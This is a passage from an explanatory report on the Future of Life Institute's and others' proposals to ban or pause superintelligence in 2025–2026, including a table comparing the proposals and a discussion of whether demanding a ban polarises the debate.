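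FLI turned to more specific demands at the UN General Assembly in September. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and Altman and Amodei had addressed the Security Council. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the talk of pacing but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to license AI systems before both development and release, make companies liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that could not comply from its market.

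| Text | What it would stop | Until when | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Superintelligence; self-improving systems | The same two conditions, with "can" for "will"; no end date for self-improving systems | An independent overseer, not named |
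| Sanders bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI | Permanently; until federal rules exist | A new federal department |
| Aguirre's UN demands, September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | Not specified | Each country, for its own market |
| Team Human's pledge, October 2026 | Nothing outright; asks for a slowdown | Not specified | International agreements |

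Aguirre's list was the first FLI text to describe how a country could act without waiting for a world authority. A government cannot stop a foreign lab from training a model, but it can bar the company from selling in its market, which gives a company that wants customers in many countries a reason to comply. The threat is weaker against a lab that mainly works for its own government. Aguirre also named recursive self-improvement as the main thing to halt. Two months later Amodei, the head of a frontier lab, proposed limits on the same process.

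Neither development shows that the statement persuaded Amodei or the 22 countries. Aguirre himself said the warnings that opened the session were about the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the demand for a ban polarises

Some people who take the risk seriously think that asking for a ban does harm because it divides people who might otherwise agree and gives opponents a line of attack. Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, thought opponents had used the 2023 pause letter in this way. Once opponents can describe everyone worried about AI as wanting to stop it, someone proposing a modest rule, such as making labs publish their safety plans, must first explain that they are not trying to shut the industry down.

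Krishnan labeled the 2025 statement "Stop AI," and the label mattered because he worked at the White House, which would have to agree to any American ban.

FLI's Ben Cumming countered in The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The statement's signers did not split along party lines, and polls show similar views among Democrats and Republicans. But that agreement does nothing to persuade Krishnan, and the critics fear a different split, between people who want a prohibition and people who would accept something milder.

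Opinion on the ban may still split along party lines, more because of the bill than the statement. Both of the bill's sponsors are progressives, and the Los Angeles Times presented it as a sign of how the left of the Democratic Party approaches AI. If Republican voters come to think of the ban as Sanders's idea, Bannon's signature will do less to persuade them.

The better reply to the critics is that opponents also attacked much milder proposals. Leading the Future was raising money against AI regulation in general, and Trump rejected Amodei's request for a slowdown, which did not involve a ban. If people in power refuse both, the call for a ban did not deprive moderates of an agreement they could otherwise have had. Calls for a pause or a ban didn't stop lab leaders from supporting milder texts either. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement two months after the pause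 letter, and many more leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months after the call for a prohibition. A strict demand may even make a moderate one look reasonable, though the order of events doesn't show whether the call for a ban had this effect.
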